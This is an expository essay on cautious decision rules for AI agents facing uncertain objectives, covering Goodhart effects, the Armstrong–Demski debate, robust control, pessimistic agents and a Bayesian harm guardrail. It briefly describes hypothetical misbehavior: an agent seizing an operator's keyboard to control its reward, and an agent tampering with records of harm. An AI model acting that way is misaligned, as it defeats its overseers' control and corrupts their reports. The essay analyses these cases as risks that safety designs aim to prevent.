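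Lara Buchak made this last point in the fullest defence of risk aversion as rational. In Buchak's theory an agent has utilities, probabilities and a function r, where r(p) is the weight given to a chance p of doing better than the worst outcome. A gamble with two outcomes is worth its worst utility plus r(p) times the difference between the two. With r(p) = p², the robot's shortcut is worth −30 + 0.81 × 40 = 2.4, and the robot takes the known path. Buchak argues that a gamble as a whole has features, such as its worst outcome and its spread, that an agent may reasonably care about when deciding how to pursue its ends. Independence rules this out. If Buchak is right, rationality allows a range of attitudes to risk, and something other than rationality has to determine which one an agent takes.

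Good's theorem may fail even for agents that maximize expected utility. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with 60 positions and a hand that you can read only to within one position. For 60 cents, you can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd, or one that pays a dollar if it is even. Before you look, neither bet is worth buying. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of the three are even, so you bet on even and lose. The same happens wherever the hand is, so you would do better not to look, provided that a glance really gives you the evidence they describe.

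They argue that a weaker principle still holds. It is always worth making your act depend on the answer to a question if you can do so for free and can choose in advance how it will depend. You lose no options, because you can still decide to do the same thing whatever the answer is. This holds for cautious agents too. If asking is free, the robot's plan of asking first scores 10 under H1 and 4 under H2, while the known path scores 4 under both. The worst-case rule, CVaR and the entropic rule all rank asking first at least as high as the known path.

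## Toy models: does expected value already contain enough caution?

An agent can satisfy every axiom and still behave carefully, if its utility function gives it reason to. In a series of posts on the LessWrong forum between 2018 and 2021, the AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski debated whether such caution is enough. Armstrong argued that it is, if designers tell the agent everything they know about what people value, including how badly things can go wrong. Demski doubted that designers could ever tell it enough. Much of the debate relies on toy models, most of them small enough to solve by hand.

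### One budget and 1,005 variables

In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong (2018) imagines 1,005 variables that people might care about. All of them start at zero and can only go up. The agent knows that 5 of them matter and that 100 of the other 1,000 also matter, but not which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and investing x in a variable sets that variable to √x, so returns diminish.

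Suppose first that the agent maximizes the mean of the 5 variables it is sure about. It invests 200 in each and nothing in the rest. This is a plain Goodhart effect, because the proxy is at its maximum while 100 things people care about stay at zero.

Now suppose the agent maximizes the mean of all 105 variables that matter. It can't compute this mean, but it can compute its expected value, in which each uncertain variable counts a tenth as much as a known one. The best plan raises each uncertain variable a tenth as far as a known one, which uses a hundredth as much of the budget. There are so many uncertain variables that together they receive two thirds of the budget.

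Finally, suppose the agent maximizes the expected minimum of the 105 variables. One neglected variable can now make everything else worthless, so the agent spreads the budget evenly.

| What the agent maximizes | Spent on the 5 known variables | Level of each known variable | Level of each uncertain variable | Mean of the 105 that matter | Minimum of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 5 known | 1,000 | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
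| Expected mean of the 105 | 333 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All three agents maximize expected value. The second one hedges a good deal, and risk aversion about its objective would not change its plan. Each possible choice of the 100 variables is a candidate objective, and every candidate gives this plan the same score, 1.17. Since the plan also has the highest expected score, an agent using the worst-case rule, CVaR or the entropic rule would choose it too. The third agent is more careful because it has a different utility function. That function takes a minimum over the things people value, whereas the worst-case rule takes a minimum over candidate objectives.

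Maximizing the mean and maximizing the minimum lead to more different behavior when some variables are hard to raise. Armstrong makes up to 99 of the uncertain variables "stiff", or 40 times as hard to raise as the others. The agent that maximizes the mean leaves the stiff variables close to zero. This worries Armstrong because human value may be fragile, so that losing one ingredient could spoil the rest. When there are only a few stiff variables, the agent that maximizes the minimum gambles that none of them matters. Once there are 40, at least one almost certainly matters, and the agent raises all 1,005 variables to the same level.

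Armstrong thinks this is much closer to what people would want, but it greatly lowers the average outcome. The behavior Armstrong reports fits a rule under which the same investment raises a stiff variable only a fortieth as far as an ordinary one. With 40 stiff variables, the agent then spends 98 percent of its budget on them, although only about four of them matter. Every variable ends up at about 0.12, whereas an agent that maximizes the mean would reach an average of about 1.15 across the variables that matter. Accepting this loss makes sense only if people's values really do behave like a minimum. Armstrong allows for a softer minimum, which would let the agent make less extreme trade-offs.

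### Learning that people underestimate

*Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) considers what happens when designers patch an objective after something goes wrong. A robot crosses a grid and loses 1 point for every turn before it reaches a flag. It runs over babies on the way, so the designers add a 100-point penalty for each baby it runs over. The robot then avoids the babies but crushes vases.

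Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the patch as one example of the things it should not crush. Suppose it learns from labelled examples that people value about one object in six, at 10 points each. Crushing an unknown object then loses 10/6, or about 1.7, points in expectation, so the robot won't make a two-turn detour to save one. Its best route takes nine turns and crushes two unknown objects, for an expected reward of −12.3.

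The designers may have underestimated how many objects they value. In Armstrong's example, people turn out to value one object in three. They first tell the robot one in twelve, then one in nine after some accidents, and finally one in six. A robot that notices this pattern of corrections can go straight to one in three. Crushing an unknown object now loses 3.3 points in expectation, so a two-turn detour is worth making, and the robot crushes only one object. It has become more careful by correcting its beliefs, without changing its attitude to risk.

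The correction is possible because the robot's model already included the number that was wrong. In the comments, Wei Dai asked what would happen if the designers had overlooked some kind of harm, so that the agent gave it zero probability. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so no evidence would correct the agent. Armstrong admits that the idea of fragile value is fairly recent, and that before somebody thought of it, nobody could have asked an agent to estimate how fragile value is.

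Dai also asked about waste, since an agent that stays unsure forever keeps spending resources on things that people might value but don't. Armstrong considers this waste acceptable if maximizing a single wrong objective would probably be worse, especially if human values have diminishing returns to resources.

### Unequal stakes and lost options

Expected value already accounts for an argument often made for caution, that an agent has a little to gain and a great deal to lose. In the first section's example, the shortcut is 34 points worse than the known path under H2. If it were more than 54 points worse, a robot maximizing expected reward would stay on the known path. Similarly, a self-driving car facing the same odds as a robot vacuum and using the same rule would be far more careful, because its mistakes do more damage. Unequal stakes are therefore a reason to estimate the losses accurately.

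An agent can learn little from comparisons about the size of the worst losses, but it can include this uncertainty in its beliefs too. The robot in the previous section was not risk-averse, yet it kept to the path once it assigned equal probability to scores of −300 and −30 under H2. If the designers leave this uncertainty out of the agent's beliefs, a risk-averse rule can substitute for the calculation.

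Economists in the 1970s also studied irreversible losses. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop land that nobody could later restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry showed that a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even by risk-neutral standards.

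Fisher and Hanemann (1989) explain the result in *Option Value* with a two-period model. Let D and P be the uncertain second-period benefits of having developed the land and of having preserved it. A planner who will learn nothing more can expect at most the larger of the two averages, max(E[D], E[P]). A planner who preserves the land now and learns the benefits before the second period can then choose whichever option is better, and so expects E[max(D, P)]. This is at least as large as max(E[D], E[P]), and the difference is the *option value* of preserving the land. A planner who develops the land in the first period gives up this value.

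Suppose the robot has to cross the country twice, the nests will never recover, and it will find out before the second crossing whether people mind. If it takes the shortcut now, it scores 10 on each crossing under H1 and −30 on each under H2, for an expected total of 12. If it takes the known path first, it scores 4 now and an expected 9.4 later, for a total of 13.4, so it should wait. The option value is 9.4 − 6 = 3.4, the same as the value of a free answer in the first section.

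Fisher and Hanemann's example is a wild relative of corn, found in a remote part of Mexico, that might help breeders create a perennial crop. They assume that developing the land has expected future benefits of $3.1 billion, against $0.8 billion for preserving it. The option value is still $0.33 billion, so developing the land is justified only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that. They point out that this result does not depend on risk aversion.

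This kind of option value depends on learning. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn as the conditions for it. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the matching rule that investors should commit only when waiting would cost more than the information is worth. The robot loses 2 points by waiting on the first crossing, so it should wait only if it has at least a 59 percent chance of learning the answer in time. If it has no chance of learning in time, the fact that nests never recover matters only because it affects the size of the loss.

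Fisher and Hanemann also assume that developing the land teaches the planner nothing. If the robot could find out what people think only by walking on the new terrain, it would have less reason to wait. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but that it fails for planners who strongly dislike benefits that vary over time.

*Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* (Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal, 1998) studies uncertainty about values directly. Later generations may value a resource such as oil more than people do now, or less. If the two possibilities balance in expectation, the best rate of use is the same as if nobody expected any change. People should save more oil only if the possible increase outweighs the possible decrease. In this model, news about preferences rescales the value of the remaining oil without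 changing the best way to use it, so the option to wait for the news has no value. The answer is more complicated for a forest, which people also value for its own sake.

An agent that likes to keep its options open may not be risk-averse. Kreps (1979) proved in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* that certain preferences for larger sets of options are equivalent to uncertainty about one's future tastes. For example, a diner may prefer a menu with both fish and chicken to a menu with either alone because they don't yet know what they will want.

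### When it is right to optimize a proxy

Armstrong also describes a case in which the agent should ignore one of its candidate objectives completely. A robot can stand on a left square or a right square. Under one objective it earns a point for each turn on the left, and under the other a point for each turn on the right. The robot gives the first objective a probability of 50.1 percent and the second 49.9 percent. It has no way to learn more, so to maximize expected reward it should go left and stay there forever.

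Somebody who wants the robot on the right would accept a policy of always serving the likelier objective if they didn't yet know which one the robot would find more likely. The policy looks unfair to the second objective, but the alternative is to walk back and forth, which wastes turns.

In Armstrong's view, people fear such behavior because their real situation is different. A learning method that favors simple objectives may give the true one too low a probability. Some false objectives may be much easier to satisfy, or have larger units, and so attract most of the agent's effort. And people's values usually have diminishing returns. Even if returns diminish very slowly, with the nth turn on a square worth about 1/(log n + 1), the robot keeps going back to both squares. Armstrong concludes that designers who deal with all of these problems need not greatly fear Goodhart effects, and thinks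 the first problem is the hardest.

It also matters whether the objectives conflict. If the robot finds a square worth 0.7 under the first objective and 0.5 under the second, it will stay there, because the expected reward is 0.6. But it will also settle on a square worth 1.5 under the first and −0.1 under the second, even though that harms the second.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that this analysis applies only to an agent that can't learn about its true objective. An agent that can learn will almost always do worse if it treats the most likely objective, or the average one, as the true one. Armstrong agreed. If the robot in this example had 100 turns and used one to ask about its objective, it would earn about 99 points instead of an expected 50.

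A designer may also know very little about how a proxy fails. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong writes the true objective as U = V + W, where V is the proxy and W is its error. If the agent thinks that W is as likely to be any given function as the negative of that function, the errors cancel and it simply maximizes V. But people who worry about Goodhart effects expect that maximizing V would leave them worse off than some default plan. A factory that maximizes straight pieces of metal, for instance, may end up making fewer usable nails. If they are right, moving from the default plan to the plan that maximizes V lowers W by more than it raises V. For an agent that shares this belief, the errors no longer cancel, and it stops maximizing V alone.

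This helps less than it seems to because, as one commenter noted, the new information counts against one particular plan. If W could be almost any function, the agent can switch to a very different plan that also has an extremely high V and that it has learned nothing about.

### Demski's objections

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) asks why optimizing an average of several roughly correct proxies should be safe if optimizing one is dangerous. The average is itself a roughly correct proxy. It may be closer to the truth and hold up for longer, but it could fail just as badly under enough optimization pressure.

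Defenders of expected value reply that averaging over candidate objectives makes the agent hedge. Demski thinks the incentive is weak, because the agent will still do something that is terrible under one objective for moderate gains under many others. Suppose an agent is half sure that it should make paperclips and half sure that it should make staples. It could make objects that serve as both, but if each takes more than twice as much material as an ordinary paperclip or staple, the agent will do better in expectation by putting all its material into one product.

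Suppose that all candidate functions score plans from 0 to 1, and that the true function has weight w. A plan that fully satisfies the true function has an average score of at least w, and a plan that abandons it has an average score of at most 1 − w. The agent is therefore certain not to abandon the true function only if w is above one half. In the following example, w is 0.4.

| Plan | Score under the true function (weight 0.4) | Score under every other candidate (total weight 0.6) | Weighted average |
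|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the others | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Serve the true function | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Compromise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Armstrong answered in the comments that this assumes values roughly proportional to resources. If people lose a great deal whenever some key variable collapses, scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If serving the others scored −10 under the true function, the average score for serving them would be −3.4, and the agent would compromise. This is a good answer when the true function has a substantial weight, but if its weight were one in a thousand, the loss would have to be about 500 times the usual gains to have the same effect.

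Demski accepts that the worst case is unlikely, because the candidates all have to fit the same evidence and will therefore agree about many things. But they agree mostly about familiar plans, the kind that people have already judged. A powerful search for the highest average score will tend to favor unfamiliar plans, since these are more numerous and their scores vary more. It may find plans that score extremely high under most candidates and terribly under a few.

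One commenter objected that strong disagreement among candidate objectives should make the agent stop and ask. Demski replied that asking won't always be worthwhile. Eventually the agent will have only candidates that its evidence can't tell apart, and it will then optimize their average as hard as it can.

Another assumption is *realizability*, which means that the true reward function is among the candidates. Many guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on it, and without it the agent's beliefs may never converge, however much evidence comes in. Demski considers the assumption implausible for an agent that is a small part of the world it reasons about, and doubts that people have an exact utility function for the agent to find. Armstrong responds by defining the true function as the result of a particular procedure for working out people's preferences, which guarantees that it exists and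 that a large enough set of candidates contains it. The agent's objective then depends on the procedure, which people could also get wrong.

The same commenter suggested a weaker condition. The true function need not be among the candidates, as long as each plan it would score badly also gets a bad score from at least one candidate. A robot could spare the nests because one of its candidates penalizes damage to rare plants that grow in the same place. This helps a cautious agent more than one that maximizes expected reward. Under the worst-case rule, a single bad score can be enough to rule out a plan, while in an average the other candidates' scores can outweigh it.

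Demski also mentions combining the candidates by raising each score to the power of its candidate's weight and multiplying the results. A plan that scores 0 under any candidate then gets 0 overall, so in the table the agent chooses the compromise, which gets 0.5, over the other two plans, which get 0. Maximizing this product is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of the score, which is the smooth model of ambiguity aversion with a logarithm for φ. The rule is therefore risk-averse about objective uncertainty. It also requires scores that are never negative, so the choice of zero point matters a great deal.

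Calibration is a separate problem. An agent is calibrated if plans it expects to be worth a certain amount turn out to be worth that amount on average. Suppose plans with an estimated value above 0.99 have usually turned out to be worth 0.5. A calibrated learner would lower those estimates and choose plans with estimates just below 0.99 instead. A Bayesian agent whose candidates are all wrong may never make this correction. But calibration comes from experience, so it offers little protection against extreme plans the agent has rarely or never tried.

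Demski concludes that the case for maximizing expected value is unclear, not that doing so is wrong. Maximizing expected value would be best if the true function were drawn at random from the agent's distribution, or if that distribution exactly represented the designers' beliefs. A distribution programmed into a machine is unlikely to meet either condition.

### Can a prior absorb the case for caution?

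Armstrong returned to the question in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). The post divides the variables that might matter into three groups. More of a *valuable* variable is better. A *necessary* variable, such as the existence of conscious minds, makes all the valuable ones worthless if it fails. A *disastrous* variable, such as the absence of suffering, carries a penalty that grows exponentially as the variable falls. The agent knows how many variables in each group matter, but not which ones.

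An agent that averages over the possibilities is already conservative. It counts a valuable variable in proportion to the chance that it matters. If a necessary variable has a 10 percent chance of mattering, letting it fail reduces the expected total from the valuable variables by 10 percent. For a disastrous variable, the agent multiplies the exponential penalty by the chance that the variable matters, and a severe penalty is still large after this multiplication.

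Armstrong compares this agent with one that maximizes the minimum over all the possibilities. Suppose there are a trillion trillion candidates for necessary variables and only one of them matters. The minimum-maximizing agent will let none of them fail, whatever it could gain. It does even worse if one has already failed. In the worst case, that variable is the one that matters, so nothing the agent does for the valuable variables raises its minimum. It would give up almost all of their value, however great, for a tiny chance of restoring the failed variable.

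Armstrong draws a general argument from this. Anyone who recommends a minimum rule should have a reason to expect it to work better than an average. If the reason is that the average leads to some problem, the designers can ask how bad the problem is and how much they would give up to avoid it, and build that into the utility function. The improved average then avoids the problem and still allows sensible trade-offs. Armstrong doesn't claim to have fully proved this.

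The argument is strong against reasons for extra caution that designers can state and quantify, such as unequal stakes. It is weaker when the reason for caution is that they have probably missed something. Armstrong recognizes that little harm follows if the designers get the number of important variables somewhat wrong, but that an agent maximizing the average may sacrifice a variable they forget or put in the wrong group. An AI whose objective mentions only GDP and human survival will give no weight to happiness. The worst-case rule would not protect happiness either if every candidate objective left it out.

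A prior also can't reproduce the worst-case rule in general. In the robot's original choice, an agent that maximizes expected reward keeps to the known path if it gives H2 a probability above 15 percent. If the shortcut scored 100 under H1 instead of 10, the agent would keep to the path only if that probability exceeded 74 percent. The worst-case rule keeps the robot on the path in both cases. To imitate the rule, a designer would have to change the prior for each decision, and the prior would no longer describe anyone's beliefs. Armstrong could fairly reply that the rule is wrong in the second case, where a 90 percent chance of gaining 96 points easily justifies the risk.

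### Adversaries and wrong beliefs

A comment on Armstrong's 2021 post offers a counterexample in which an enemy chooses which variables matter. A driver has to cross a minefield where every route passes over some possible mine positions. The enemy has a limited number of mines, some of them duds, and wants the driver to hit a live one.

The simplest version has two roads and one mine. The driver thinks the mine is on the northern road with probability 0.6. To minimize the chance of an explosion, the driver takes the southern road, and an enemy who can predict this puts the mine there. If the driver tosses a coin to choose the road, the chance of meeting the mine is one half wherever the enemy puts it.

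A Bayesian can answer that the driver should have included the enemy in the model. The driver would then give each road a probability of one half, and maximizing expected value would allow but not require the coin toss. But this prior contains caution only because the driver chose it by looking for the most harmful distribution of mines, which is the reasoning behind the worst-case rule.

Demski uses game theory, even though nobody is hiding people's values from an agent in this way, because a guarantee that holds whatever the truth turns out to be has the same mathematical form as doing well against an opponent. Demski therefore thinks an answer to Goodhart effects should account for methods that choose at random, such as quantilizers, which pick from the top fraction of a trusted set of actions.

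The 2023 *AISC team report*, by a team at the research program AI Safety Camp, examines the disagreement. The team starts with a proxy that is right on average for every action. The highest proxy score still tends to be an overestimate, and an agent with ideal beliefs corrects for this by maximizing the expected true value given the proxy score. In one example, some actions have much larger errors than others. A very high proxy score is then mostly error, and the agent does best to choose an action with only a moderately high score. The team concludes that Bayesian reasoning does beat Goodhart's law in this sense.

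A real agent has only an estimate of the ideal beliefs. Its expected value is therefore itself a proxy for the expected value under the ideal beliefs, and maximizing it can cause a new Goodhart effect. For example, suppose that true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the agent believes the errors in its proxy scores have the same distribution. It will halve every score, so it rates an action that scores 10 at 5 and one that scores 4 at 2, and chooses the first. If errors for actions like the first really have a standard deviation of 3, the first action's expected true value is only 1, and the agent should have chosen the second.

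The agent could also hold beliefs about how wrong its estimate might be, but the team expects this to help little. Those beliefs would also be estimates, subject to their own Goodhart effect, and if they helped much, the agent must have made its first estimate poorly. The team still expects the first layer of Bayesian reasoning to reduce the problem. Their best guess is that a good prior has to contain everything the designers know about where the proxy might fail, including rules such as not killing people, but they say they are confused about what would make such a prior correct.

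## Theorems about acting on a wrong posterior

An agent's posterior can be wrong because its prior was wrong, or because people don't choose the way its model assumes. Several theorems show that risk aversion protects against such errors. An agent that uses CVaR or the entropic rule ranks plans exactly as if it maximized expected reward against an imaginary opponent, who can shift the agent's probabilities toward candidate objectives that give a plan low reward. The rules differ in how much they let the opponent shift those probabilities.

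### Caution as insurance against wrong probabilities

As Simeone explains, CVaR at level α is the lowest expected reward under any belief that gives each candidate objective at most 1/α times its posterior probability. The lowest value comes from shifting as much probability as this limit allows onto the worst candidates, so CVaR equals the average reward over the worst fraction α of the posterior.

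In the robot's example, the shortcut is worse than the known path once the probability of H2 exceeds 0.15. The robot estimates this probability at 0.10, so it is wrong to cross if its estimate is too low by a factor of more than 1.5. The two plans tied at α = 2/3 in the first section because using α allows for an error of up to a factor of 1/α, which is 1.5 in that case. A smaller α allows for a larger error.

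The entropic rule has no fixed limit. The opponent can choose any belief q over the candidates, but pays for moving away from the posterior p. The price depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(q‖p), which is the average of log(q/p) under q. It is zero when the two beliefs are the same and grows as they separate. The entropic score of a plan with reward u is then

−(1/θ) × log E_p[exp(−θu)] = min over q of { E_q[u] + (1/θ) × KL(q‖p) }

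The proof is short:

- Let q* be the belief that multiplies each candidate's posterior probability by exp(−θu) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Candidates under which the plan does badly gain probability.
- Writing out the definition of KL(q‖q*) shows that, for every q, the quantity in braces equals the entropic score plus (1/θ) × KL(q‖q*).
- A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the beliefs are equal. The minimum is therefore the entropic score, and the opponent reaches it by choosing q*.

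For the shortcut, the opponent's choices are as follows.

| θ | Opponent's probability for H2 | Expected score under that belief | Price of the shift | Entropic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| 0.022 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | −8.0 | 8.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | −24.3 | 15.8 | −8.5 |

The robot stops crossing when θ passes about 0.022. The formula also guarantees that, whatever the right probabilities are, the plan's expected reward under them is at least its entropic score minus 1/θ times their KL divergence from the posterior. A small error in the posterior can therefore bring the expected reward only slightly below the entropic score.

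### Robust control and the fear of misspecification

Engineers first used this kind of reasoning to design controllers that keep working when a machine differs from its mathematical model. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought it into economics. Their decision maker has a single model, suspects that it is an approximation, and ranks policies by the formula above. They write λ for 1/θ, so a low λ means that the opponent faces only a small penalty for shifting probabilities and the decision maker is very cautious.

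Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, extend this to a decision maker with several models, all of which may be wrong. They separate the fear of *ambiguity*, where one of the models is true but the decision maker doesn't know which, from the fear of *misspecification*, where the true model may not be among them.

Suppose two surveys put the probability of H2 at 0.05 and 0.12. The shortcut's expected score is then 8 under the first survey and 5.2 under the second. A robot that is averse only to ambiguity uses the lower figure and takes the shortcut, because 5.2 is more than the known path's 4. A robot that also guards against both surveys being wrong applies the entropic rule to each. With θ = 0.022 it gets 6.9 and 2.9. It uses 2.9 and stays on the known path, even though the shortcut has the higher expected score under both surveys.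 Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that, within their family of rules, only plain maxmin expected utility always prefers the plan with the higher expected reward when all the models agree on which plan that is. They call a decision maker who uses this rule neutral toward misspecification.

Their axioms use two rankings. One contains only the comparisons that the decision maker is sure about, and it may leave some pairs of plans unranked. The other is complete and determines what the decision maker does. Two axioms connect them:

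- *Consistency*: if the first ranking puts one plan at least as high as another, so does the second.
- *Caution*: unless the first ranking puts an uncertain plan at least as high as a sure outcome, the decision maker chooses the sure outcome.

Two further axioms give special status to the models the decision maker is considering. For instance, if two plans are certain to have the same result under every model, the decision maker is indifferent between them. Together with some standard conditions, these axioms hold exactly when the decision maker scores each plan by the lowest value, over all beliefs, of its expected utility plus a penalty that grows with the belief's distance from the nearest model. The KL penalty is one example.

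The shortcut scores 6.9 under one survey and 2.9 under the other. These fall on either side of 4, so the first ranking doesn't decide between the routes, and the caution axiom selects the known path. An agent could fear misspecification without accepting this axiom. According to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), dropping it while keeping the other structural axioms leaves a wider family of rules, which still evaluate a plan robustly under each model but may combine the evaluations differently. A robot that averaged them would get 4.9 and take the shortcut. The theorem therefore describes an agent that already prefers sure things when in doubt, and gives no independent reason to be one.

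Penalizing the opponent based on the squared relative change in each probability improves on the variance penalty from the first section. The opponent's best reply usually lowers the expected reward by a constant times the variance, as the variance penalty does. But the opponent can't push a probability below zero, and this removes the variance penalty's main defect. With the plan that scores 4 under H1 and 44 under H2, the most the opponent can do is set the probability of H2 to zero, which leaves an expected score of 4 before the opponent's penalty is added. The plan therefore never ranks below the known path, however cautious the agent is.

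### How large an error do these theorems allow for?

In each of these results, the designer supplies the size of the posterior's error, through α or θ, and the theorem gives the best plan against errors of that size. The agent cannot use these results to find out how wrong its posterior is.

No degree of risk aversion protects against a posterior that gives the true objective zero probability. Multiplying zero by 1/α still gives zero, and the KL divergence is infinite for any belief that gives weight to a candidate the posterior rules out. If the robot had never thought of H2, it would cross however cautious it was. The theorems therefore don't answer Demski's objection about realizability.

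Errors in the likelihood can also be far larger than a modest α or θ allows for. Suppose somebody compares recordings of the two routes and picks the shortcut. With β = 0.5, the Bradley–Terry model gives this choice a probability of about 4 in 100 million under H2, so the robot lowers the probability of H2 from 0.1 to about 5 in a billion. But people sometimes press the wrong button. If one choice in twenty is a coin toss, the probability of H2 should be about 0.003, which is about 600,000 times as high, while CVaR at level 0.1 allows for only a factor of ten.

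In this case the robot should cross anyway, since 0.003 is well below 0.15. Now suppose the shortcut scores −4,000 under H2. With the correct probability for H2, the shortcut's expected score is about −2, and the robot should keep to the known path. But the Bradley–Terry model assigns almost no probability to choosing something this bad, so a single mistaken click all but rules out H2. CVaR at level 0.001 would still let the robot cross. The entropic rule would stop it only at a θ just above 0.5, more than twenty times the value that was enough before. The worse the shortcut is under a hypothesis, the more firmly one mistaken click rules that hypothesis out. A likelihood that allows for such mistakes would be a much less drastic remedy than this much risk aversion.

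Sometimes data can bound the error. Simeone considers an agent that estimates probabilities from the frequencies in past cases and then plans for the worst distribution near those frequencies. If the set it plans against contains the true distribution with probability 95 percent, the agent's worst-case score is a lower bound on its real expected reward with the same probability. With two possible states, the standard formula gives a margin of 0.05 after about 880 independent cases. A company that had sent robots to 880 similar places and later learned what each community wanted could use this to rule out an error as large as the one from 0.10 to 0.15. A robot serving one group of people has no such frequencies, because there is only one true objective and the robot never observes it directly.

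### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent meant to avoid disasters nobody has described to it. The agent considers candidate *world-models*. Each predicts both what the agent will observe and what reward it will get, between 0 and 1, so its uncertainty about the objective is combined with its uncertainty about the facts.

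The agent adds world-models to a set in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a fraction β (unrelated to the β in the Bradley–Terry model). It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the set. If the robot's two hypotheses were its only models, the set would contain only H1 at β = 0.85, and the robot would cross. At β = 0.95 the set would contain both hypotheses, and the robot would take the known path.

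Such an agent would seldom try anything new, so it has a mentor, who may be a person. At each step it decides whether to hand over control:

- It draws one world-model from its posterior and one guess about how the mentor behaves, and works out how much reward the mentor would earn in that world.
- It compares this with the worst-case value of its own best policy, plus a random positive amount.
- It defers if the mentor's figure is higher. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

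Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers falls to zero. The agent does better in their example, where the mentor chooses between heads and tails at random, although heads brings a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time, whatever β is.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E that a program could check for within the limits on computation that define the model class, a sufficiently high β makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause E. The argument goes like this:

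- For the true world-model, the class contains a copy that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.
- Until E happens, the copy and the truth fit the evidence equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities, c, stays what it was in the prior.
- The posterior probability of the truth is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior probability w. The chance that it ever drops below w/k is at most 1/k.
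- If β is close enough to 1, the copy therefore stays in the collected set. Any policy that causes E at once then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers.

The probability that the agent respects the precedent throughout its life is at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w). If the truth starts with a probability of 0.01 (w = 0.01) and the copy is a hundredth as probable (c = 0.01), a 95 percent guarantee requires β to be at least 0.999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which would increase w but not c. Even with w near 1, β would have to be about 0.9995.

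The theorem applies to good and bad events alike. Walking on the new terrain is itself unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot would wait for its mentor to go first, even if nobody cared about the birds. If the mentor walked there and rewards continued as before, this would refute the copy that predicted disaster, and the robot could follow.

Cohen and Hutter address objectives more directly in an informal argument in their appendix. Suppose an operator types in the agent's reward at a keyboard. The reward might be whatever number is typed, or it might be how satisfied the operators are, and both models fit everything the agent has seen. An agent that maximizes expected reward might seize the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set assigns seizing the keyboard no more value than it has under the second model, which is presumably very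 little. Cohen and Hutter don't consider this settled, and they think reassuring arguments need more rigor than worrying ones.

All their theorems assume that the true world-model is in the agent's class. They can make this assumption nearly harmless by including every world that a program could simulate, but then no computer could run the agent. Their performance results describe only the long run. They also report that Chris Gaskett found, in 2003 experiments, that an extreme worst-case rule did more harm than good.

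### A guardrail for another agent

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar mathematics for a separate system that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks those that are too likely to cause harm. The paper compares the problem to a committee in which one member has the right theory of the world, but nobody knows which. That member may be outvoted, but if the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member estimates, the true probability can't be higher.

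When the data points are independent and come from one fixed distribution, the guardrail can keep implausible theories from dominating by multiplying each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts. It then uses the theory with the highest product. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable, so the chosen theory must predict at least as high a probability of harm as the true one. Its prediction is therefore an upper bound on the true probability of harm. The theorem doesn't include an estimate of how much data is needed.

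An agent that changes its behavior as it learns doesn't produce data of this kind, so Bengio and colleagues use a different rule. They rank theories by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and those ranked above it. (This α isn't the level in CVaR.) If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in the set is never below the true theory's prediction. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01, a 95 percent guarantee requires α below 0.0005. As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, the system has to be more cautious if its designers gave the true theory a lower prior.

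They also describe two theories that differ only in whether harm means that something bad happened or that somebody recorded it. While the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two theories. A small enough α keeps both, so the guardrail could block a first attempt to tamper with the records. Similarly, the robot's data cannot distinguish H1 from H2 when people only ever compare walks along the known path.

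If the true theory isn't among the candidates, a weaker form of the result for independent data still holds. The posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth in relative entropy (KL divergence). This helps little if harm is rare, because a theory can predict ordinary events better than all its rivals and still be badly wrong about the one event the guardrail is meant to prevent.

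### Choosing from a fixed set of records

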